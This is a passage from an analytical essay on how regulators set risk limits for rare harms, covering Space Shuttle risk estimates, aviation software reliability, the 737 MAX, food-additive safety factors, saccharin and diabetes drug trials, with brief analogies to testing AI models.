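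The ranking of dangers was less helpful. Flight International reported in early 1996 that a study by the contractor SAIC attributed 90 percent of the danger during the Shuttle's ascent to the boosters and main engines. The next fatal damage during an ascent came from foam that broke off the fuel tank. One loss can't refute the 90 percent estimate, but a safety budget divided in those proportions would have left little money for preventing foam damage.

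### Why the early flights came to look more dangerous

After Columbia, NASA raised its estimate of the Shuttle's risk to about one in 100, even though the vehicle was becoming safer. NASA had been changing the design to prevent another such accident, and the later retrospective analysis estimated the improvement at about 35 percent. A spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that the risk estimate had gone up "because we have a better understanding" of the vehicle.

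*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the latest probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to earlier versions of the Shuttle, using 30 years of knowledge about how it could fail. It put the risk for the first flight at one in 12. A newspaper report on a similar internal study, reproduced by collectSPACE, gave a risk of one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with Challenger's final flight.

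The estimated risk of the early Shuttles rose because analysts revised their list of scenarios and the probabilities they gave them, although the vehicles themselves had not changed. Foam could always damage the wing, and the joints could always leak. The increase is an after-the-fact measure of completeness uncertainty, and critics of PRA would expect it.

The retrospective figures are uncertain too. At those odds NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing one or none would have been about 25 percent, so the figures are plausible. But a somewhat lower risk would fit the record just as well. Analysts who know which two things went wrong may also give those failures too much weight.

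Hamlin's most useful finding may be that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. Benjamin and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve, with the risk halving about every 40 flights. With only two losses it is hard to choose between these patterns, but the steps match what NASA did. It flew with known O-ring damage for years and fixed the joint only after Challenger, so the successful flights in between did not make the next one safer.

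### Limits on the chance of losing a crew

NASA now requires companies that carry astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the calculated chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission to no more than one in 270. *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, an essay on the dangers of spaceflight, quotes this limit from NASA's certification document, along with separate limits of one in 1,000 for the ascent and one in 1,000 for the return. A spacecraft that only just met those two limits could have a risk of at most about one in 590 for the months in between.

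The limits sensibly apply to the mean of a probability distribution. A supplier can't meet them by quoting its most likely value and ignoring a small chance that the risk is far worse, because that chance raises the mean.

But nobody can check a risk of one in 270 per flight by flying, because showing with 95 percent confidence that a spacecraft was that safe would take about 800 flights in a row without a loss. A vehicle with a one in 100 risk would have an 82 percent chance of completing its first 20 flights safely. Any judgement that a new spacecraft meets the limit therefore depends on calculation, and the Shuttle's history suggests that the calculation will leave something out.

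Benjamin and colleagues, one of whom worked in the safety office at NASA headquarters, propose adding a margin for this. They compared early failure rates with the rates that known causes would have produced. The table applies their ratios to the limit of one in 270.

| System | Actual early risk divided by known risk | Calculated risk needed to meet 1 in 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About 1 | 1 in 270 |
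| Atlas rocket | About 3 | 1 in 810 |
| Shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 | 1 in 2,700 |

The differences have plausible causes. Delta's designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, while Soviet engineers developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. The proposal therefore gives designers a reason to prefer proven technology and to take their time. But someone still has to judge which of these histories a new spacecraft most resembles. That judgement can change the required figure tenfold, and a company trying to meet the limit would prefer the history that makes it easier to meet.

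It therefore matters who reviews the calculation. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the Shuttle's programme manager had been responsible for safety as well as schedule and cost, and recommended giving safety to an independent technical authority. Jones notes that in 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA's commercial crew programme had not separated these responsibilities.

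## Probabilities too small to test: flight software and the one-in-a-billion rule

Airliners have to meet a far stricter limit than NASA's one in 270. The manufacturer has to show that any failure condition that would kill several people, such as the loss of all flight controls, is "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer can test a system long enough to demonstrate this, and nobody has found a convincing way to calculate it for software.

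### Where one in a billion came from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, sets stricter limits on the probability of failures with worse results. The limits below come from its 2024 guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis*.

| Class of failure condition | Typical result | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
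| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

British regulators derived the strictest figure for Concorde. By the FAA's account, they started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. Adding up the probabilities of every dangerous failure condition was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

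0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

All three inputs were rough, and the regulators chose the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions partly for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each just within the limit, its systems alone could cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the regulators had started with for accidents from all causes. The FAA does not treat the limit as exact and may accept a result up to three times higher. It also says the values are not targets for the accident rate.

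The limit is also less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if one system failed at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of that failure. An aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically, so the chance that at least one of them does is higher.

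The FAA also does not rely on the calculated probability alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

For hardware, engineers reach one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities they can check. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, and a second part fails once in a million hours. If a catastrophe requires both, its probability is one in a billion per hour. Airlines' records can support both figures, but the product is right only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look separately for events that could cause both failures, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error.

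### How much testing would be enough

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So after *n* trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If each flight hour counts as a trial, demonstrating a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion hours without a failure.

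| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

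In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as testers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first fix and 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted curves to the failure rates of six such programs and extended them to one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the curves held that far beyond the data, finding the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

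The bugs that remain are the ones that rarely cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An observer who is confident of a million failure-free hours after such a test must have been confident of roughly that many before it began.

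These results also depend on the test resembling real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one setting to the other.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to help with something harmful, and none succeeds. The upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent, so the result is consistent with as many as 10,000 successes if users made a million similar attempts. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need three million attempts with no successes. The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers try ten prompts 30 times each, they have only ten trials of how the model responds to a new prompt, and the bound is about 26 percent. The bound also covers only attempts like those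 tested, so it does not apply to someone who is better at elicitation than the testers or who keeps changing the prompt until one works.

### Why three programs are not much safer than one

Engineers can back up a pump with a second pump, but a second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first. They can instead have three teams write separate programs from one specification and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli gave an example in which each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. The approach is appealing because it needs little testing. Three million runs without a failure, or about 35 days, would support the failure rate assumed for each version.

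Without independence, the failure rate in this example could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of about 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still tend to make mistakes in the same places. They accept that extra versions make a system more reliable, but by much less than one would expect from multiplying the failure rates.

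Shared failures can also be too rare to measure directly by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 10 million. An engineer who assumed independence would estimate about one shared failure in 10 billion hours, which is too optimistic by a factor of 1,000. Yet a 100-year test would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding no shared failures. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can disprove independence for unreliable programs but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

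### Rules for writing software instead of a failure rate

The aviation industry responded by assigning no failure rate to software. The committee that wrote the 1985 version of DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, had looked for a way to set numerical requirements. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it concluded that no existing method of estimating the probability of software errors was trustworthy enough. Manufacturers instead follow rules for specifying, writing, checking and documenting their programs, with stricter rules where a failure would be worse. The FAA calls this development assurance and accepts it for systems too complex to test exhaustively.

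Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could confirm it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They preferred to design systems that do not need such reliable software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and a plant that needs more protection has to get it from a separate system. This approach is more honest but would be hard to copy in an aircraft whose flight-control software has to work all the time.

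Butler and Finelli predicted in 1993 that, without a major change in methods, disasters caused by software would almost certainly become more frequent. The FAA judged in 2024 that its combination of backups, rules and numbers had proved acceptable in service. That record is good evidence that the combination works as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular program meets the one-in-a-billion limit, or which of the rules are useful.

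Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. Nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about errors in the simulator.

Some experts whom Littlewood and Strigini respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults, because the numbers made it easy for people to deceive themselves. Others cited the two researchers' own arguments to defend the existing rules. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both, arguing that anyone who prefers one set of rules to another must think it will lead to fewer accidents, which is a judgement about probability. They suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program may contain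 no dangerous faults, instead of converting it into a failure rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

After two crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reviewed Boeing's analysis. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major". The maximum allowed probability was therefore about one in 100,000 per flight hour instead of one in a billion, and the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe did not apply.

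Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately. It tested this assumption with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controlled, not the broken sensor. On a real flight, the broken sensor would also set off a stall warning and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia faced all of this at once and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail surface. On the aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off but appears to have switched it back on, and the crash killed 157 people.

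Better data on sensor failures would not have corrected the rating, because the assumption about pilots determined which limit applied. Boeing also had evidence against that assumption. Business Jet Traveler reports that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume four. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing also did not simulate the loss of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, because it considered that combination extremely improbable.

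The FAA's 2024 guidance still treats the probability of crew error as infeasible to calculate. If the crew can recognize the fault and the necessary actions do not overload them, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will succeed, which amounts to setting the probability of crew error to zero in a calculation.

On December 3, 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a change to MCAS there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet (4,800 aircraft over 30 years, according to the committee). They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. At the rate of use in Littlewood and Strigini's example, a fault that just met the one-in-a-billion limit would cause about half a crash in that time, so the estimated risk was about thirty times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

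The aircraft kept flying until the second crash. The FAA had already sent pilots an emergency directive, and Aerospace America reports that the agency thought this was enough. Good Morning America reports that the analysis was meant to set a timetable for the repair, and that the agency's head, Steve Dickson, later admitted that the analysis showed an unacceptable risk.

The estimate may help explain why officials were willing to wait. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service and a repair expected by July 2019, the chance of another crash before the repair was roughly 2 percent. But the result scales with the guess about how many pilots would fail. If one in ten would, the same calculation gives about 150 crashes over the fleet's life and a chance of around 20 percent before the repair.

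The analysts had some reason to doubt their guess that only one crew in 100 would fail. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, and one had crashed. At that failure rate, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights was about 2 percent. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the analysts could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but two flights could not justify a figure as low as one in 100.

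Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended that the agency take more account of uncertainty when it uses these estimates to make decisions. According to Transportation Today, the reviewers also wanted future versions of the method to include human reliability.

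## Margins set by convention: food additives and drug trials

Food and drug regulators also guard against harms too rare to measure, but they seldom calculate a probability of failure. They usually pick a margin and apply it to every product of the same kind. Toxicologists, for example, divide a dose that did not harm laboratory animals by 100 to get a dose that people may eat every day. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking the makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80 percent increase in heart risk before approval. Both numbers were partly arbitrary. Regulators have used the factor of 100 for about 70 years, but the FDA moved to drop the 80 percent requirement in 2020.

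### Dividing by 100

Lehman and Fitzhugh of the FDA proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Toxicologists feed groups of animals different doses of an additive in long studies, then divide the highest dose at which they observed no harm by 100. They call the result the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without "appreciable risk".

The highest harmless dose of the sweetener saccharin in rats was 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, according to *Safety and efficacy of sodium saccharin when used as a feed flavour*. Dividing by 100 gives 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 350 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person.

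The original choice of 100 was arbitrary, according to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013). Toxicologists assumed that it covered differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food strengthen each other's effects. In 1957 an expert committee of two United Nations agencies accepted the same number and also called it arbitrary. The committee gave further reasons for it, such as the small number of test animals and the difficulty of estimating how much of an additive people eat. It did not say how much of the 100 each reason accounted for.

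By the early 1980s toxicologists were explaining the factor of 100 as ten for differences between species times ten for differences among people, which left no margin for mixtures of chemicals. An international panel on pesticide residues considered mixtures in 1981 but kept its methods, because the possible combinations were unlimited and the data scarce. The European Commission's scientific advisers later made roughly the argument that 100 was large enough to cover mixtures anyway, but the panel did not. Since the factor stayed the same while the reasons given for it changed, those reasons probably did not determine it.

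### The evidence for ten times ten

In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten into two parts, one for how much of a chemical reaches the tissues and how quickly the body clears it, and one for how strongly the tissues react. An international chemical safety programme adopted a modified version in 1994, and European regulators still use it.

| Source of difference | Absorbing and clearing the chemical | Reaction of the tissues | Combined |
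|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

Renwick had data on only a few medicines and artificial sweeteners. To estimate how much people differ in absorbing and clearing a chemical, he used seven compounds. For five of them, the standard deviation among healthy adults was at most 80 percent of the mean. If people follow a bell curve with that spread, the value that 99 percent of them fall below is:

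1 + 2.33 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9 times the mean

Renwick raised this to 4 because the studies were small. The bell curve is a poor choice here because, with so wide a spread, it gives about one person in ten a negative value, which is impossible. A curve that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale has no negative values and gives 4.0 times the mean. Renwick's figure was therefore reasonable for most of these compounds, but only for healthy adults.

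The other parts have weaker support. Martin and colleagues report that Renwick's data could have justified a factor of 10 for differences between species in absorption and clearance alone, and more than 2.5 for differences in how people's tissues react. His tentative overall factors ranged from 1.2 to 7,500. Renwick openly chose parts that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

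The starting dose can also be unreliable. A small study can miss an effect, so weaker studies tend to give a higher "harmless" dose and therefore a higher limit for people. Martin and colleagues cite cases in which the supposedly harmless dose could have had effects as large as 25 percent. AI developers face the same problem when weak elicitation produces a low score that understates a model's capabilities.

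Toxicologists can avoid much of this by using a benchmark dose. They choose a response, such as harm to 10 percent of the animals, estimate the dose that would cause it, and start from the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. A better study narrows the interval and usually raises the starting dose, so a company has a reason to test more thoroughly.

Toxicologists generally want an acceptable daily intake to add no more than about a one-in-100,000 to one-in-a-million risk. Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether dividing by 100 achieves this. They also reject the common belief that the factor is a worst case, since Renwick himself described it only as adequate.

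Regulators can replace part of the factor when they have data on a particular chemical. In *Re‐evaluation of sucralose (E 955) as a food additive*, European assessors concluded that sucralose probably reduced animals' weight by acting directly on the gut. The amount reaching the blood therefore made no difference, so they could set each of the two parts of the factor that cover absorption and clearance to 1. With the other two parts at their usual values, the factor would fall from 100 to 8.

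### Saccharin and the shape of a curve

Dividing by 100 gives a limit but does not predict how many people an additive will harm. In the 1970s American officials tried to calculate that number for chemicals that caused cancer in animals, because many scientists thought that even a tiny dose carried some risk.

Saccharin became the best-known case. The FDA proposed to ban it in 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose feed was 5 percent saccharin, equivalent to about 800 diet drinks a day for a person. *Saccharin Risks*, a chapter of a 1977 report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that such doses are normal in cancer tests because researchers can afford only about 100 animals, so they need a dose that gives cancer to at least a tenth of them.

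They then have to estimate the risk at ordinary doses by extending a curve far below the data. In a 1981 report on cancer risks from the environment, the Office of Technology Assessment compared three such curves, each set so that a dose of 1 gives tumours to half the animals. The table shows how many animals in a million would get tumours under each curve.

| Dose | One-hit curve (a straight line at low doses) | Log-logistic curve | Log-normal curve |
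|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/4 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1/16 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 1/100 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 1/1,000 | 700 | 260 | 3.5 |
| 1/10,000 | 70 | 16 | 0.001 |

No experiment of practical size could distinguish the curves at a sixteenth of the dose. At a ten-thousandth of the dose, the highest estimate is 70,000 times the lowest. In the 1970s, different dose models produced risk estimates for saccharin that differed by a factor of millions.

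Testing more animals helped little. A federal laboratory gave a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to measure risks as low as 1 percent. Two of the models fitted to the results still differed by a factor of 100 in their estimates of the dose that would carry a one-in-a-million risk of liver cancer. One analyst thought the data favoured the higher dose, but another thought several models fitted about equally well.

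*Sweet Truth* (1984), a Reason magazine article critical of the FDA's method, reports that the agency's highest estimate for saccharin was in the low thousands of bladder cancers a year. The FDA had assumed that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls, and that people are as sensitive as rats. *Saccharin Risks* likewise gives estimates of up to several thousand cases a year, which could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

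Those who estimated this wide range worried mainly about its upper end. Several thousand cases were already a large fraction of all the bladder cancers in the country. A hundred times as many would have far exceeded the total, which was possible only if most of the cancers had yet to appear.

Later evidence pointed the other way. *A review of epidemiological studies on artificial sweeteners and bladder cancer* (1985) combined studies of more than 5,000 patients with the disease and found no increase in risk among saccharin users. Among 27,000 diabetics, who tend to use more sweetener, the bladder cancer death rate was 30 percent lower than expected. Such studies could miss a small effect, but probably not one that caused a large fraction of cases.

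Biologists also found a likely reason for the tumours. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners* describes how saccharin at high doses binds to proteins in rats' urine and helps form crystals that scrape the bladder. Human urine is different. According to OEHHA, California's office for environmental health hazards, the World Health Organization's cancer agency decided in 1999 that this mechanism does not apply to people. If the tumours require these crystals, a dose too low to form them carries no such risk, and extrapolating in a straight line to low doses was wrong even for rats.

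Some scientists still objected when the United States took saccharin off its official list of carcinogens in 2000. CSPI, an American consumer group, complained in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that nobody had done a better human study since 1980.

The limit from the hundredfold factor changed much less than the calculated risk. Food Safety Magazine's *EU Says Artificial Sweetener Saccharin Unlikely to Cause Cancer* reports that European regulators raised the acceptable daily intake from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram. The expected number of cancers, meanwhile, went from thousands a year to probably none. This stability made the margin more useful to food companies and officials, but it does not show that the margin was more accurate, because the margin never implied a number of cancers that anyone could check.

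### One in 100,000 for impurities in medicines

Regulators still use straight-line estimates for small amounts of carcinogens that manufacturers can't entirely avoid. Making a medicine can leave traces of chemicals that damage DNA. An international guideline links a limit of 1.5 micrograms a day to an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a collection of safety limits from many fields.

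On a straight line, the dose for that risk is a fifty-thousandth of the dose that gives tumours to half the animals:

0.5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

If this were literally true, and ten million people took such an impurity at its limit every day for life, about 100 of them would get cancer because of it. Around 1980 about a quarter of Americans could expect to develop cancer anyway, so no study could detect those 100 cases on top of the 2.5 million already expected. If the log-normal curve in the table were right instead, the risk to each person would be less than one in a billion.

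The figure of one in 100,000 therefore reflects how strict the rule is more than how many people will get cancer. The Office of Technology Assessment thought officials could use any of the curves to rank chemicals, as long as they used the same one for all of them. The choice of curve became critical only when officials wanted to weigh an expected number of cancers against a benefit. A straight line is usually a cautious choice, although it can understate the risk at low doses if some people are unusually sensitive.

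### How much worse a new drug may be

Drug companies often cannot compare a new drug with a placebo, because leaving patients with a dangerous disease untreated would be unethical. Instead, they run a non-inferiority trial, in which they compare the new drug with an established one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a stated margin.

The margin comes from older trials that did use a placebo. Suppose that 10 percent of patients on a placebo had a stroke within a year, compared with 6 percent of those on the older drug. The benefit was 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 6 points. The FDA discounts this benefit in two steps:

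1. It starts from the cautious end of the interval, 2 points. A new drug that was 2 points worse than the older one might be no better than a placebo.
2. It decides how much of those 2 points patients can afford to lose. For serious outcomes the answer is often half, which gives a margin of 1 point.

The new drug passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for its extra strokes is below 1 point.

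This calculation assumes that the older drug still works as well as it did in the old trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. It can fail if the new trial has different patients or doses, or if other treatments have improved. For example, if most patients now take better blood-pressure pills, the older drug might lower the stroke rate by only 0.8 points instead of 4. A new drug that did nothing would then be 0.8 points worse than the older one, which is inside the margin, so a large enough trial would probably pass it.

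The trial can't reveal this failure, because it has no placebo group. The FDA looks at whether the older drug's benefit was consistent from trial to trial, and whether the new trial has similar patients and doses to the earlier ones. If treatment has changed a lot, the agency can discount the old benefit further before it sets the margin, though the size of the extra discount is a matter of judgement.

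The choice of half in the second step is also partly a convention. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so a margin half as wide would need about four times as many patients. A drug can also pass more easily when the trial is run carelessly, because if many patients in both groups stop taking their pills, the two drugs will look alike whatever their real effects.

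Even so, this margin is easier to argue about than the factor of 100. Someone who thinks strokes have become easier to prevent can assume a smaller benefit in the first step and recalculate the margin.

### The heart risk of diabetes drugs

*Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* describes the FDA's limits for diabetes drugs as a kind of non-inferiority test. The statistics are similar, but the companies compared each new drug with a placebo while both groups continued their other treatment, so they did not need to assume anything about an older drug. The FDA had no older drug's benefit to derive a margin from, so it had to decide directly how much extra heart risk it would tolerate.

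The FDA approved diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, which was expected to prevent complications. In 2007 an analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone (Avandia), a widely used diabetes drug, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent and of death from heart disease by 64 percent. Companies' trials before approval were too small and short, and their patients too healthy, to settle whether a drug raised such risks. In a background paper for its advisers, the FDA (2018) counted only 40, 38 and 18 heart and circulation problems in the original trials of three drugs it had reviewed around 2008. Even if 40 events were split evenly between a drug and its comparison, the trials could not have ruled out an 80 percent increase in risk.

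The FDA's rule used the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA also weighed the drug's other risks and benefits, so meeting the limit did not guarantee approval.

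The lower figure came roughly from expert opinion. At a meeting in July 2008, most of the FDA's advisers thought that an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable. The agency did not explain its choice of 1.8, but practicality is a likely reason. For a drug that has no effect on the heart, the number of events that gives a 90 percent chance of passing is about:

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln limit)²

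| Upper limit | Events needed | Patient-years of follow-up | Highest measured risk ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | About 3,500 | 1.26 |
| 1.3 | 611 | About 17,000 | 1.11 |

The follow-up figures assume that 3.5 percent of patients have an event each year, roughly the rate in a large trial of the drug saxagliptin. A limit of 1.8 therefore let a company sell its drug after a trial about a fifth the size. One such trial, of semaglutide, was designed to continue until at least 122 events had occurred.

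The first limit was a weak test. With 122 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 30 percent would have had about a 43 percent chance of passing. The FDA knew the limit was not enough by itself and told companies that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. Only the later trial could reliably detect a moderate increase.

By 2018 companies had finished eight trials under the rule. None found an increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, and some found a decrease. Empagliflozin reduced deaths from heart disease, and *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* describes an unexpected benefit of canagliflozin for the kidneys. Doctors changed their treatment guidelines as a result. The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover, including more hospital stays for heart failure with saxagliptin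 and more amputations with canagliflozin.

The companies made these discoveries by following thousands of high-risk patients for years, which they could have done under a different limit or none. But without a rule, they would have had less reason to run such large trials.

The trials were a heavy burden. The saxagliptin trial enrolled 16,492 patients. The liraglutide trial enrolled 9,340 in 32 countries and ran from 2010 to 2016, according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*. AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018) reports that concerns about cost were a main argument for changing the requirement.

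In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether to keep requiring companies to rule out extra heart risk for every new diabetes drug. The trade publication Pink Sheet (2018) reported that they split 10 to 9 in favour of keeping the requirement, but agreed almost unanimously that the agency should drop the limits of 1.8 and 1.3.

The narrow vote is understandable, because eight good results are limited evidence about the next drug. Even if 31 percent of new diabetes drugs raised heart risk, a random sample of eight would still have a 5 percent chance of showing no bad result. The eight drugs also belonged to only three classes, so they are weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way. Some companies may have abandoned riskier drugs because they expected them to fail the test, in which case the rule was working even though no tested drug failed.

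In March 2020 the FDA proposed a replacement that covers more than heart risks, according to *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020). Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* reports that the agency withdrew the 2008 rule and asked instead for longer exposure to each drug, a wider range of safety checks and a more varied group of patients. This should catch more kinds of harm, but smaller trials would be more likely to miss a modest increase in heart attacks.

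### Which margins can evidence correct?

Twelve years of trials gave the FDA good reason to reconsider its diabetes rule, because heart attacks are common enough to count. Regulators get much less feedback on the factor of 100 for food additives. If the allowed dose of an additive harmed one person in 100,000, probably nobody would notice, so the factor's long use is weak evidence that it is the right size. A compute margin for an AI model could stay in use for the same reason, if nobody can observe how close a model came to causing harm.

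Toxicologists have better evidence for some of their smaller conventions. When they have only a 90-day animal study, European assessors divide the harmless dose by an extra factor of 2, because longer exposure might do more damage. Researchers can check this factor because many chemicals have been through both short and long studies. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison, based on 289 pesticide evaluations, in which the harmless dose for rats was on average 2.5 times higher in the short studies than in the long ones.

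Much of that gap came from how the rats were dosed. Their feed contained a constant concentration of pesticide, but young rats eat more for their weight than older ones, so the average dose per kilogram of body weight was lower in the long studies by a factor of 1.7. A later analysis of 2,200 rat studies found that harmless doses were similar regardless of study length.

This makes the factor of 2 easy to defend. It has a stated derivation, and toxicologists know which new data would change it and when it does not apply, such as when a chemical builds up in the body or the short study did not look for the relevant kinds of harm.

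Officials could derive a replacement for the factor of 100 in a similar way. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), treats a default factor as one that should be large enough for a chosen share of chemicals. To cover 95 percent of chemicals, assessors would estimate how widely chemicals differ and set the factor accordingly. They would need a larger factor if they were unsure of that estimate. One chemical in 20 would still need more protection than the factor gave, but officials would have chosen that share openly.

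The factor of 100 would be hard to change. Bennekou and colleagues, writing for EFSA in October 2026, kept it but recommended that an international group of experts re-examine its basis. They noted that EFSA could not change it alone because regulators all over the world use it. Regulators can still depart from it in individual cases. The American regulation *Safety factors to be considered*, published in the eCFR, sets the factor at 100 "except where evidence is submitted which justifies use of a different safety factor".

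## Rules for deciding with uncertain numbers

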